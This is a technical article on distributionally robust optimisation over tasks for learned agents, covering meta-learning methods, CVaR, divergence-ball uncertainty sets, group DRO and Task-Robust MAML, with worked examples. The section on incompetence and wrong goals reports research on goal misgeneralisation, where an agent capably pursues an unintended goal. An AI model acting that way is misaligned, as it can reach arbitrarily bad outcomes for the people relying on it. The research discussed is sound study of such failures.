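# Distributionally robust optimisation over tasks and worst-case generalisation in learned agents

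## Tasks, adapting agents and what an average hides

Distributionally robust optimisation over tasks is a method for training a machine-learning system to handle many related problems. Standard training samples problems at random and maximises the system's average performance. The robust method considers a set of problem mixtures that might differ from the training mixture, and maximises performance on the mixture in that set where the system does worst. This matters particularly for learned agents, which act in an environment over many steps, such as a simulated robot arm, a driving program or a language model that shops on a website. Such an agent can perform very well on average and still fail on one kind of road or one kind of customer, and its designers rarely know beforehand which kind it will encounter.

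### Tasks, returns and the training objective

A task is one problem the agent may face, with its own data, dynamics or reward. Driving in heavy rain is one task and driving in fog is another. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state (the dynamics), a distribution over starting states and a reward function. All of these parts could differ between tasks, but *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) notes that in practice tasks usually share their states and actions and differ only in reward, dynamics or starting states. Ordinary prediction problems also fit this definition, since a classification problem is a task whose episodes last a single step.

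Researchers differ in how much they include in one task. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a robotics benchmark in which pushing a puck to two different targets counts as two tasks. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) instead treated a whole alphabet as one task, although each alphabet yields many separate character-recognition problems. This choice affects robustness because training for the worst task protects only the units defined as tasks. An agent can therefore do well on every alphabet and still do badly on particular letters.

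The task distribution, written $p$, gives the probabilities with which tasks $\tau$ turn up in training or in use. On any one task the agent collects rewards $r_t$, and their sum over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$, is the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The return varies from run to run because both the environment and the agent's choices involve chance. The task loss $L(\theta,\tau)$ of an agent with parameters $\theta$ is therefore an expectation: the negative of the expected return on task $\tau$, once the agent has had its chance to adapt. For prediction problems it is the expected error. Average training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters that solve

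$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\,[\,L(\theta,\tau)\,],$$

with the mean over a sample of training tasks standing in for the expectation.

### Two ways to adapt

Adaptation is the change in an agent's behaviour after it has seen a little data from a new task. Beck and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a robot chef. The robot doesn't know where the pots and spices are in a new kitchen, and learning to cook from scratch in a customer's home would be slow and possibly dangerous. Meta-learning trains the robot across many kitchens so that it needs little experience in the next one. An inner loop adapts the agent to a single task, while an outer loop adjusts the shared parameters so that the inner loop works better across tasks. This requires much more training data, and the adaptation procedure may fit the training kitchens too closely.

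One kind of inner loop is a few steps of gradient descent from a learned starting point. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced this method, known as MAML. Write $\ell_\tau(\theta)$ for the loss on task $\tau$ of a model with parameters $\theta$ and no adaptation. For each sampled task, MAML estimates this loss from a handful of examples and takes a step of size $\eta$ downhill:

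$$\theta'_\tau = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell_\tau(\theta).$$

MAML then measures the loss of the adapted parameters on fresh data from the same task, so that $L(\theta,\tau)=\ell_\tau(\theta'_\tau)$, and moves the starting point $\theta$ to reduce the total loss over the sampled tasks. The outer gradient passes through the inner step, which introduces second derivatives. In reinforcement learning, the handful of examples is a few trajectories from the starting policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), and the fresh data are new trajectories from the adapted policy. Only the adapted parameters enter the objective, so a starting point that performs poorly on every task can still be a good solution if it improves quickly. Newer methods still build on MAML. For instance, *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) adds written task instructions as a signal for adaptation.

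The other kind keeps the parameters fixed. The policy takes as input the whole history of the current task (states, actions and rewards so far), so its behaviour can change as the history grows. In the simplest version, RL², a recurrent neural network keeps its memory from one episode to the next until the task ends. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) represents the agent's uncertainty about the task explicitly. An encoder network reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector that stands for the task, and the policy acts on this belief and the current state. During training, a second network must predict past and future states and rewards from the vector, so the vector has to contain information about how the task works. The second network is not needed at test time, and the agent adapts without any gradient steps.

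Zintgraf and colleagues show the benefit of this in a small grid world where the goal is in an unknown cell. An ideal searcher sweeps the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode, does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level from the third episode. A common alternative, which guesses a cell, walks there and guesses again, needed six episodes. The sweep is efficient because the agent starts with a sensible belief, learned from the training tasks, about where goals lie. Changing the weights on the training tasks therefore changes both how such an agent explores and how well it does once it has worked out which task it faces.

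The two mechanisms also generalise differently. According to Beck and colleagues, MAML's gradient steps can learn any task under some conditions, whereas an RL²-style agent has difficulty generalising to tasks outside its training distribution.

Agents built on language models adapt by the second route, using the context window as memory. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model over trials of up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection, which is added to the record of earlier attempts in its context. The training objective credits early attempts with part of the reward from later ones. On Minesweeper, this model solved 44.1% of boards at the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best agent trained with conventional reinforcement learning. Within three attempts, the figures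 were 74.4% and 55.1%. Which agent has the lower task loss depends on how much adaptation is allowed, so any comparison of worst cases has to fix that first. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to settings with several agents.

### Knowing the task and having to infer it

Multi-task training also uses many tasks, but it identifies the current one for the agent. In the multi-task half of Meta-World, the policy usually receives a label, a string of zeros with a single 1 marking the current task, and researchers test it on the tasks it trained on. The meta-learning half omits the label and reserves five tasks for testing. Under the current convention, which *METTA* (2026) follows, the agent in these larger suites sees the position of its goal but has to work out what kind of manipulation it faces. The meta-learning problem is much harder. With ten training tasks,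 Yu and colleagues measured a success rate for RL² of 86.9% on those tasks and 35.8% on the five held-out tasks.

Whether an agent knows its task or must infer it affects the trade-off between worst-case performance and performance on other tasks. An agent that knows its task can in principle learn a separate behaviour for each one, so it can improve on a hard task without getting worse on the others, unless the network is too small or the tasks interfere in training. An agent that must infer its task has to act the same way in all tasks that look alike until it has seen enough to tell them apart, and opening actions that are safe in the worst of these tasks may be wasteful in the rest.

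Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) built a test with this structure in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. The agent must reach a target on the far side of an abyss, and the short route is a bridge that rain makes slippery. The intensity of the rain defines the task, and the agent must infer it. VariBAD trained for average performance learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off, while the versions trained for the worst tasks took the long way round.

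### What the mean conceals

The same choice can be put in bare numbers. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks and two policies to choose from.

| | Loss on tasks 1–9 | Loss on task 10 | Mean loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Policy B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Average training selects A, which is the right choice if a single operator faces all ten tasks repeatedly and the losses add up. It stops being right when different people face different tasks, because whoever has task 10 bears four times the loss they would under B and gets no benefit from A's performance on the other nine. Greenberg and colleagues raise a similar concern for businesses. If a tenth of clients report poor performance, new clients may stay away however good the average is.

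Choosing A also stops being right when the mixture of tasks changes. Let $q$ be the probability of task 10 in use. The mean loss of A is then $1+9q$, while that of B stays at 2.5, so B is better when $q$ exceeds one in six. In training $q$ was one in ten, so a fairly small error about how common the hard task is can reverse the ranking. A's mean of 1.9 does not reveal this. Some objectives are compromises between the mean over all tasks and the loss on the single worst task, such as the mean over the worst few per cent of tasks (conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR).

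Real gaps can be wider than this invented one. Collins and colleagues trained MAML on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, to tell twenty characters of one alphabet apart after a single example of each. Its mean accuracy on the training alphabets was 99.2%, but its accuracy on the worst of them was 33.9%. The gap comes from how the alphabets were weighted. Average training drew each alphabet in proportion to the number of different twenty-character sets it could supply. An alphabet of 21 characters supplies 21 such sets and one of 40 supplies about 138 billion, so small alphabets barely affect the mean. A version trained for the worst alphabet reached 82.4% on its worst one, and its mean fell to 92.2%. Gaining nearly fifty points on the worst alphabet for a loss of seven in the mean looks like a good trade, though the size of these changes depends heavily on how uneven the original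 weights were.

Better adaptation does not by itself close the gap between average and worst-case performance. Jiang and colleagues also tested their agents on six types of household chore in a text-based simulator, two of which were absent from training. Conventional reinforcement learning succeeded on 95.5% of the simplest chores but only 36.0% of those that involve placing two objects, a type absent from training. Its unweighted mean over the six types was about 71%. Their meta-learning agent raised the mean to about 85% and the success rate on the worst type to 50.2%, but the difference between the two stayed at roughly 35 percentage points. Many benchmarks would record only the improvement in the mean. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), for example, Meta-World's official metric is the mean success rate over all evaluation tasks.

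Training for the worst task still leaves an average within each task, because the task loss is itself a mean over repeated runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two levels by estimating the success probability on each problem from repeated attempts, then averaging over problems to get the headline figure. A headline of 90% could come from an agent that always solves nine problems in ten and never the tenth, or from one that fails one run in ten on every problem. In the second case all tasks have the same loss, so reweighting them doesn't change the objective, and robustness over tasks doesn't help. Unreliability from run to run is still a problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on measures that include consistency between runs, and found that recent gains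 in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### Incompetence and wrong goals

A high task loss also does not show why an agent failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that fails in two different ways. It has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, and in training it learns to follow a partner that visits them correctly. When the experimenters turn its view upside down, it can no longer cope with the task and gets stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead swap the partner for one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows as skilfully as before and accumulates negative reward, even though it can observe that reward. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is still capable but pursues the wrong goal.

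The second failure can be the worse one. An agent that is stuck or acts at random in this environment usually scores about zero, whereas the one that follows the bad guide scores far below zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) conclude more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with an internal model of its environment. A more accurate model should reduce incompetence in new situations, but if the agent has the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal more effectively. Putting more weight on high-loss tasks treats both failures alike, because the weights depend only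 on the loss.

Training for the worst mixture of tasks usually worsens average performance. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the objective optimises, given a particular set of mixtures and measure of loss, and on what a low worst-case loss in training implies for tasks the agent has never met. It may imply nothing, either because changing the task weights leaves the trained agent as it was or because the task that matters could not appear in training.

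## From the average to the worst case: one family of objectives

For a fixed agent, the loss $L(\theta,\tau)$ on a task $\tau$ drawn from the training distribution $p$ is a random variable, written $L$ below. Average training minimises its mean. The robust objectives minimise other summaries of $L$ that depend more heavily on its high values, which come from hard tasks. One parameter, the tail fraction α, connects most of these objectives, and each objective is the expected loss under the worst task mixture in a particular set.

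### Quantile, tail mean and maximum

The quantile $v_\alpha$, which finance calls the value-at-risk, is the smallest number such that at most a share α of tasks have a loss above it. An operator who promises that no more than 20% of customers will see a loss above some figure is quoting $v_{0.2}$. The quantile's drawback is that it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. In the ten-task example of the previous section, policy A has a loss of 1 on nine tasks and 10 on the tenth, so $v_{0.2}=1$. It would still be 1 if the loss on task 10 were 1,000. Policy B has a loss of 2.5 on every task, so its quantile is 2.5, and minimising the quantile would select A.

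Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) repairs this by averaging the quantiles over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha v_u\,du .$$

This is the mean task loss over the worst α share of tasks. With α = 0.2, task 10 makes up half of policy A's tail and tasks with a loss of 1 make up the other half, so the mean is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Policy B again has 2.5, so it is now the better policy.

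CVaR is often defined as the mean loss of the tasks at or beyond the quantile, which is correct when losses vary continuously, as Greenberg and colleagues assume, but can fail when tasks have the same loss. In the ten-task example, all ten tasks are at or beyond the quantile of 1, so this definition would give the ordinary mean of 1.9. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, avoid the problem by rescaling the tail of the loss distribution, which splits the tied tasks in the right proportion. Their α is the share of tasks outside the tail, so their CVaR at 0.7 is the CVaR at α = 0.3 here.

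The min-max objective minimises the loss on the worst task, $\min_\theta\max_\tau L(\theta,\tau)$. CVaR equals the mean loss at α = 1 and approaches the maximum as α goes to 0. With a finite list of tasks, it reaches the maximum once α is no larger than the probability of the worst task, which happens at α = 0.1 for policy A.

Wang and colleagues object to min-max training because the worst task may be extremely rare, and the agent then becomes cautious for almost no benefit. Greenberg and colleagues add that some tasks may be hopeless. If a fatal outcome is unavoidable for certain patients, the worst loss is the same for every policy, so the objective cannot be used to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Under CVaR this happens only when hopeless tasks fill the entire tail, so a larger α makes the objective depend partly on tasks where the agent can do better.

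### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition requires knowing which tasks are in the tail, and this changes with every update to the agent. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that removes the difficulty:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\xi\in\mathbb{R}}\ \Big\{\xi+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\max(L-\xi,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here ξ is a trial threshold, and $\max(L-\xi,0)$ is the amount by which a task's loss exceeds it, or zero if the loss is below it. The expectation is over all tasks, but at the right ξ only tail tasks contribute, so dividing by α gives the mean excess over the tail.

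Raising ξ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and shrinks the second at the rate $P(L>\xi)/\alpha$, because only tasks above the threshold have their excess reduced. The sum therefore falls while more than a share α of tasks lie above ξ, and rises once fewer than α do. Its minimum is at the quantile $v_\alpha$, where it equals the quantile plus the tail's mean excess over it, which is the tail mean. For policy A at α = 0.2, the best threshold is ξ = 1, and the value is 1 + 5 × (0.1 × 9) = 5.5.

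The formula is an ordinary expectation over the training distribution, so an algorithm can draw tasks from $p$ as usual and minimise over θ and ξ together. As Wang and colleagues note, the problem is convex if the task loss is convex in θ. The loss is not convex for neural-network agents, so the minimisation is only approximate. A poor choice of the threshold ξ still does limited harm, because any ξ gives a value at or above the true CVaR, and minimising that value lowers an upper bound on the CVaR.

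### The tail mean as a worst-case mixture

CVaR has a second reading that makes no mention of tails. Let $q$ be another task distribution, and suppose that no task is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. In symbols, the density ratio $q(\tau)/p(\tau)$ is at most $1/\alpha$ everywhere. Then for any threshold ξ,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\ \le\ \xi+\mathbb{E}_q[\max(L-\xi,0)]\ \le\ \xi+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\max(L-\xi,0)].$$

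The first inequality holds because $L-\xi$ never exceeds its positive part. The second replaces $q$ by its largest permitted multiple of $p$, which is safe because the quantity inside the expectation is never negative. Since the bound holds for every ξ, it holds for the best one, so $\mathbb{E}_q[L]\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. One mixture achieves equality, namely the one that gives the worst α share of tasks $1/\alpha$ times their training probability and gives all other tasks zero. Hence

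$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L]\ :\ \frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{for all }\tau\Big\}.$$

*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) presents the minimum over thresholds and the maximum over distributions side by side in one equation. For $N$ equally likely points, the constraint given by Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* is that no point may receive a weight above $1/(\alpha N)$. With ten tasks and α = 0.2, the cap is 0.5. To maximise policy A's expected loss, a hypothetical adversary puts weight 0.5 on task 10 and spreads the rest over the other nine, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The adversary cannot raise policy B's expected loss, because every mixture gives 2.5.

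| Tail fraction α | Largest weight allowed on task 10 | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 or less | 1.00 | 10 | 2.5 |

The two policies tie at α = 0.6, where task 10 can have at most one sixth of the weight. B overtook A at the same share when the task mixture changed in use, so choosing α means choosing how far the mixture may drift.

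Minimising CVaR over tasks is therefore distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in which the uncertainty set is all the mixtures that respect the density-ratio limit. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace DRO to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They also report a general result from finance that any risk measure which, like CVaR, satisfies a continuity condition and a short list of axioms called coherence is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

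This gives the agent's designer a bound. If the trained agent's true CVaR over $p$ is 3 at α = 0.2, its expected loss is at most 3 under every mixture that makes no task more than five times as common as it is under $p$. Estimating the CVaR from a finite sample of tasks adds an error. The bound does not determine which agent is better under a mild shift. If task 10 falls to 5% in use, policy A has a mean loss of 1.45 and B still has 2.5. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, saw the same reversal in a simulation. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then gradually rotated the rule that generated the labels. Training on average loss gave the lowest mean loss with no rotation, and the most robust objective gave the lowest under large rotations.

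The worst-case loss can also depend on whether the agent or the task mixture is chosen first. In DRO, the agent is fixed before the worst mixture is chosen. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes tail training as a game in which tasks are selected first and the agent is updated in response, and presents this as an approximation. Suppose there are two tasks and two policies, and each policy has a loss of 0 on a different task and 1 on the other. If the designer commits to a policy first, the worst mixture gives a loss of 1, but a designer who sees the mixture first can choose a policy with a loss of at most 0.5. When an agent is deployed into unknown conditions, the designer has to commit first.

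### Protecting groups without labels

The density-ratio bound also covers groups of tasks that nobody has listed. Let $G$ be any set of tasks with total probability $g$. Restricting $p$ to $G$ multiplies the probability of each task in it by $1/g$ and sets the rest to zero. If $g\ge\alpha$, the ratio $1/g$ is within the limit of $1/\alpha$, so the mean loss over $G$ is no higher than CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong define the uncertainty set as all the distributions that could be a component of $p$ with a share of at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a low CVaR means a low mean loss on any group that makes up at least a fifth of the tasks, including drivers in mountain regions or customers with a rare accent if they make up that share.

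Smaller groups get a weaker bound, provided that losses are non-negative. A group with share $g<\alpha$ contributes $g$ times its mean loss to the overall average. Adding further tasks until the share reaches α cannot reduce that contribution, and no share α of tasks contributes more than $\alpha\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid G]\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{g}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha .$$

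For task 10 alone, with $g=0.1$ and α = 0.2, the bound is 11 under policy A, where the true loss is 10, and 5 under policy B, where the true loss is 2.5. For a group of 1% the factor is twenty, so the bound is rarely informative. In reinforcement learning, an agent that earns positive returns has negative losses, so a constant must be added to make every loss non-negative before the bound is applied, then subtracted afterwards. A larger constant gives a looser bound.

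Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a related guarantee for services such as speech recognition, where a company may not know its users' demographic groups or may have good reasons not to ask. They trained simple next-word predictors on tweets in two dialects of English and had 1,000 people try them as autocomplete systems. From this feedback they simulated how each group of users would grow or shrink as the company retrained its system. Robust training, whose objective did not use the dialect labels, raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority.

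According to Hashimoto and colleagues, such a bound is tight when all members of a group have the same loss. It is loose when a group that does well on average has a few very high losses, because the objective then focuses on those losses and gives little weight to the group with the worst average. They treat a single query as the unit. If the unit is instead a task, its loss is already a mean over many runs, so chance variation between runs does not loosen the bound, but differences between tasks in the same group still do.

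Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which tail training finds the worst group exactly. Data points scatter around several group centres, and the task is to choose one point close to them. At α = 1, the best choice is the average of the centres, weighted by group size. As α shrinks towards 0, the choice moves to the point that minimises the distance to the farthest centre, the same point a designer who knew the groups would choose to protect the worst one. The example assumes that all groups have equally noisy data, because otherwise the most extreme losses could come from the noisiest group even if another group had a higher mean loss.

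An objective without group labels also cannot distinguish a neglected minority from bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that mislabelled or malicious examples also have high losses, so robust training gives them more weight. The equivalent problem for tasks would be a simulator fault that makes some tasks impossible.

### Other uncertainty sets

A cap on the density ratio is only one way to limit the adversary. Where the designers do have a list of groups, group DRO allows any weights at all on them. The expected loss is then a weighted average of the group losses, and the worst weighted average puts everything on the worst group, so the objective is the worst-group loss. If each group is a single task, this is min-max training. Group DRO protects a listed group however rare it is, whereas CVaR protects every group above a certain size, listed or not. Neither property implies the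 other. Group DRO also keeps the mixture inside each group fixed, so a neglected subset within a listed group stays neglected. (Training large neural networks on this objective raises separate problems, which concern the optimisation and not the definition.)

Divergence balls limit how far $q$ may be from $p$ overall. The two most common measures of distance are

$$\chi^2(q,p)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\Big(\frac{q}{p}-1\Big)^2\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}\Big],$$

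the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The ball contains every $q$ within a radius $r$, and at $r=0$ only $p$ is left, which is average training. Papers differ on the chi-square definition: Levy and colleagues and Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of ½, while Kuhn and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues leave it out, as here. A radius of 2 in the first convention is therefore a radius of 4 in the second.

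To compare the sets fairly, we give each the smallest radius at which it contains every group holding at least a share α of the tasks. Restricting $p$ to a group with share α gives a density ratio of $1/\alpha$ inside the group and 0 outside it, so the chi-square divergence is $1/\alpha-1$ and the KL divergence is $\log(1/\alpha)$. At α = 0.2 these are 4 and about 1.61. The worst cases for policy A are as follows.

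| Uncertainty set | Worst weight on task 10 | Worst-case loss of policy A |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Density ratio at most 5 (CVaR) | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 4 | 0.70 | 7.3 |
| KL ball, radius log 5 | 0.86 | 8.8 |
| Any weights on the ten tasks | 1.00 | 10 |

All these robust sets protect every group of two or more tasks, but their values differ widely. The balls also contain mixtures that make one task seven or eight times as common, which CVaR's density-ratio cap rules out. CVaR therefore gives the tightest bound of the robust sets in the table for groups above a known size. Hashimoto and colleagues used a chi-square ball with an even larger radius, $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 16 here and large enough to let the adversary put all the weight on task 10. They chose the ball because it is easy to optimise and outperformed other divergence balls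 in their experiments.

In a KL ball the worst mixture has exponential weights. Suppose the adversary pays a price λ per unit of divergence and maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[L]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$. The solution is

$$q(\tau)\ \propto\ p(\tau)\,e^{L(\theta,\tau)/\lambda},$$

and the ball's radius determines λ. In the table's KL row λ is about 2.2, so an extra 2.2 units of loss multiply a task's weight by $e$. Task 10 ends up with some 58 times the weight of each other task, though none of the others drops to zero as tasks outside the tail can under CVaR. The exponential is sensitive to extreme losses. Duchi and Namkoong note that the KL worst case is infinite unless the loss distribution has a finite moment generating function, so even a few tasks with enormous losses can dominate it.

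The chi-square ball comes close to a penalty on spread. Writing the change in expected loss as $\mathbb{E}_p[(q/p-1)(L-\mathbb{E}_p L)]$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_p[L]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_p(L)} ,$$

a bound that also follows from a formula for the divergence in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues. Policy A has a standard deviation of 2.7, and 1.9 + 2 × 2.7 = 7.3, which matches the table exactly. The match is exact only while the mixture that attains the bound has no negative weights, which for policy A means a radius of at most 9. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) shows that for small balls and bounded losses the robust objective is a good approximation to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It is also convex whenever the loss is, while a direct variance penalty generally isn't.

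The robust objective has another advantage for larger balls. Lowering the loss on any task can never raise a DRO objective, because probabilities cannot be negative, but it can raise the penalised value. Suppose an agent has a loss of 10 on all ten tasks and then learns to solve one of them perfectly. The mean falls to 9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 3, so with $r=4$ the penalised value rises from 10 to 15. A designer using that penalty would reject a pure improvement. The worst case over the ball stays at 10, since the adversary gives the solved task no weight.

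CVaR and the chi-square ball belong to one family that Duchi and Namkoong analyse. Each member has the form

$$\min_\xi\ \Big\{\xi+c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[\max(L-\xi,0)^m]\big)^{1/m}\Big\}.$$

With $m=1$ and $c=1/\alpha$ this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With $m=2$ and $c=\sqrt{1+r}$ it is the chi-square objective, which squares the excess losses and so depends more on the extreme end of the tail. They also cite a result that every divergence-ball objective is a worst-case weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α, which makes CVaR a natural starting point.

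All the sets in the table redistribute probability among tasks that $p$ can already produce. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between tasks, can include new tasks near the old ones. These balls require a meaningful distance between tasks, and Duchi and Namkoong describe the resulting problems as computationally challenging.

### Changing dynamics and unlucky runs

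Reinforcement learning has two other objectives that go by similar names. The first comes from robust Markov decision processes. The designer specifies, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a set $U(s,a)$ of possible transition rules, and the agent plans as if the worst rule applied at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in U(s,a)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the best return the agent can guarantee from state $s$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats distributionally robust reinforcement learning as a separate extension of the standard theory. DRO over tasks is closer to the single-stage problems that Kuhn and colleagues survey, in which one decision comes before any uncertainty resolves. Here the decision is the choice of $\theta$, and $L(\theta,\tau)$ already includes the effect of everything that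 happens during the task, including adaptation.

Suppose an agent has to cross two bridges, and an icy bridge adds 10 to the loss. In one task only the first bridge is icy, and in the other only the second. The loss is 10 in both tasks, so the expected loss is 10 under every mixture of them. In a robust Markov decision process that allows ice at either bridge, an adversary chooses the conditions at each bridge separately. The worst-case loss is then 20, from a combination that occurs in neither task. Adaptation also loses its value, because the agent can no longer infer from ice on the first bridge that the second is clear. This more pessimistic model is appropriate if conditions change during an episode, for example because a part wears out or the weather turns.

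The second related objective is CVaR over the random returns within a single task, which averages the unluckiest runs. Greenberg and colleagues contrast this established objective, which applies CVaR directly to returns, with their own, which first takes the expected return on each task and then applies CVaR across tasks. The two can rank tasks differently. Suppose task X always has a loss of 2, while task Y has a loss of 0 in nine runs out of ten and 10 in the remaining one. X is worse by expected loss, at 2 against 1, but Y is worse by CVaR over runs at α = 0.1, at 10 against 2.

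This second objective is related to the first. Greenberg and colleagues cite a result by Chow and co-authors that optimising CVaR over returns is equivalent to optimising the expected return under uncertain perturbations of the environment. The perturbations share a limited budget across the episode, so the adversary cannot choose the worst transition at every step, as it can in the equation above.

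One could also pool the runs from all tasks and take the CVaR of the pool. If X and Y are equally common, the pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 is 2.8, while the CVaR over tasks is 2. The pooled CVaR is never lower than the task-level CVaR, because every reweighting of tasks is also a reweighting of runs. Training on the pooled CVaR therefore still reduces an upper bound on the task-level CVaR, but some of that training goes towards runs that went badly only by chance.

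## Training on a known list of tasks

Suppose the designers can list all $k$ training tasks, and write $L_i(\theta)$ for the agent's loss on task $i$. Min-max training then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\,L_i(\theta),$$

where the task weights $q_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The worst weights for a fixed agent are all on its worst task, so the obvious procedure is to find that task, train on it for a while and look again. But the agent would get no practice on the other tasks in the meantime, and the apparent worst task could jump around with every noisy estimate. Practical methods move the weights gradually.

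### The two-player procedure

The standard approach treats the problem as a game between a learner, which controls $\theta$, and an adversary, which controls the weights. The learner takes a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss. The adversary then raises the weights of the tasks that the agent handles badly, and the two steps repeat. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses an exponentiated-gradient step for the adversary:

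$$q_i\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_i\,e^{sL_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{sL_j}},$$

where $s$ is the step size. Earlier work had picked the worst group outright at each iteration, and the gradual update turned out to be more stable. It adds less than 5% to the running time.

For example, suppose an agent falls short of a target by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 on three tasks, and these gaps are the losses. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, the three factors are 1.11, 1.22 and 2.23. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49, so the learner's next step counts the third task twice as heavily as the first. If the gaps stay the same, a second update gives 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65, and after ten updates the third task has 99.7% of the weight. The weights depend on the sum of all past losses, so a task that was hard for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after the agent has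 learned it.

For convex losses, normal training with suitable fixed task weights can solve the robust problem, but finding those weights requires solving the robust problem first. For non-convex losses, there may be no suitable weights, as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* shows with a small counterexample. The following three policies also have no suitable fixed weights.

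| | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy E | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Policy E is best in the worst case. But with weight $w$ on task 1, C has a weighted loss of $1-w$ and D has $w$. The smaller of these is never above 0.5, so E never has the lowest weighted loss. Changing the weights doesn't help a learner that always picks the policy with the lowest weighted loss, because it will alternate between C and D.

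Fixed weights set by a simple rule can also lower worst-group accuracy in practice. In the same paper's experiments on a dataset of sentence pairs, weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for training on the average loss. Adjusting the weights during training gave 77.7%.

### Task-Robust MAML

Collins and colleagues brought this game to meta-learning in 2020, and knew of no earlier offline method that minimised the worst task loss. Their algorithm, Task-Robust MAML, keeps MAML's inner gradient step and changes the outer loop. At each iteration it draws a few tasks with equal probability and multiplies each one's contribution to the learner's gradient by its weight. The adversary's step is additive:

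$$q\ \leftarrow\ \Pi\,(q+sL).$$

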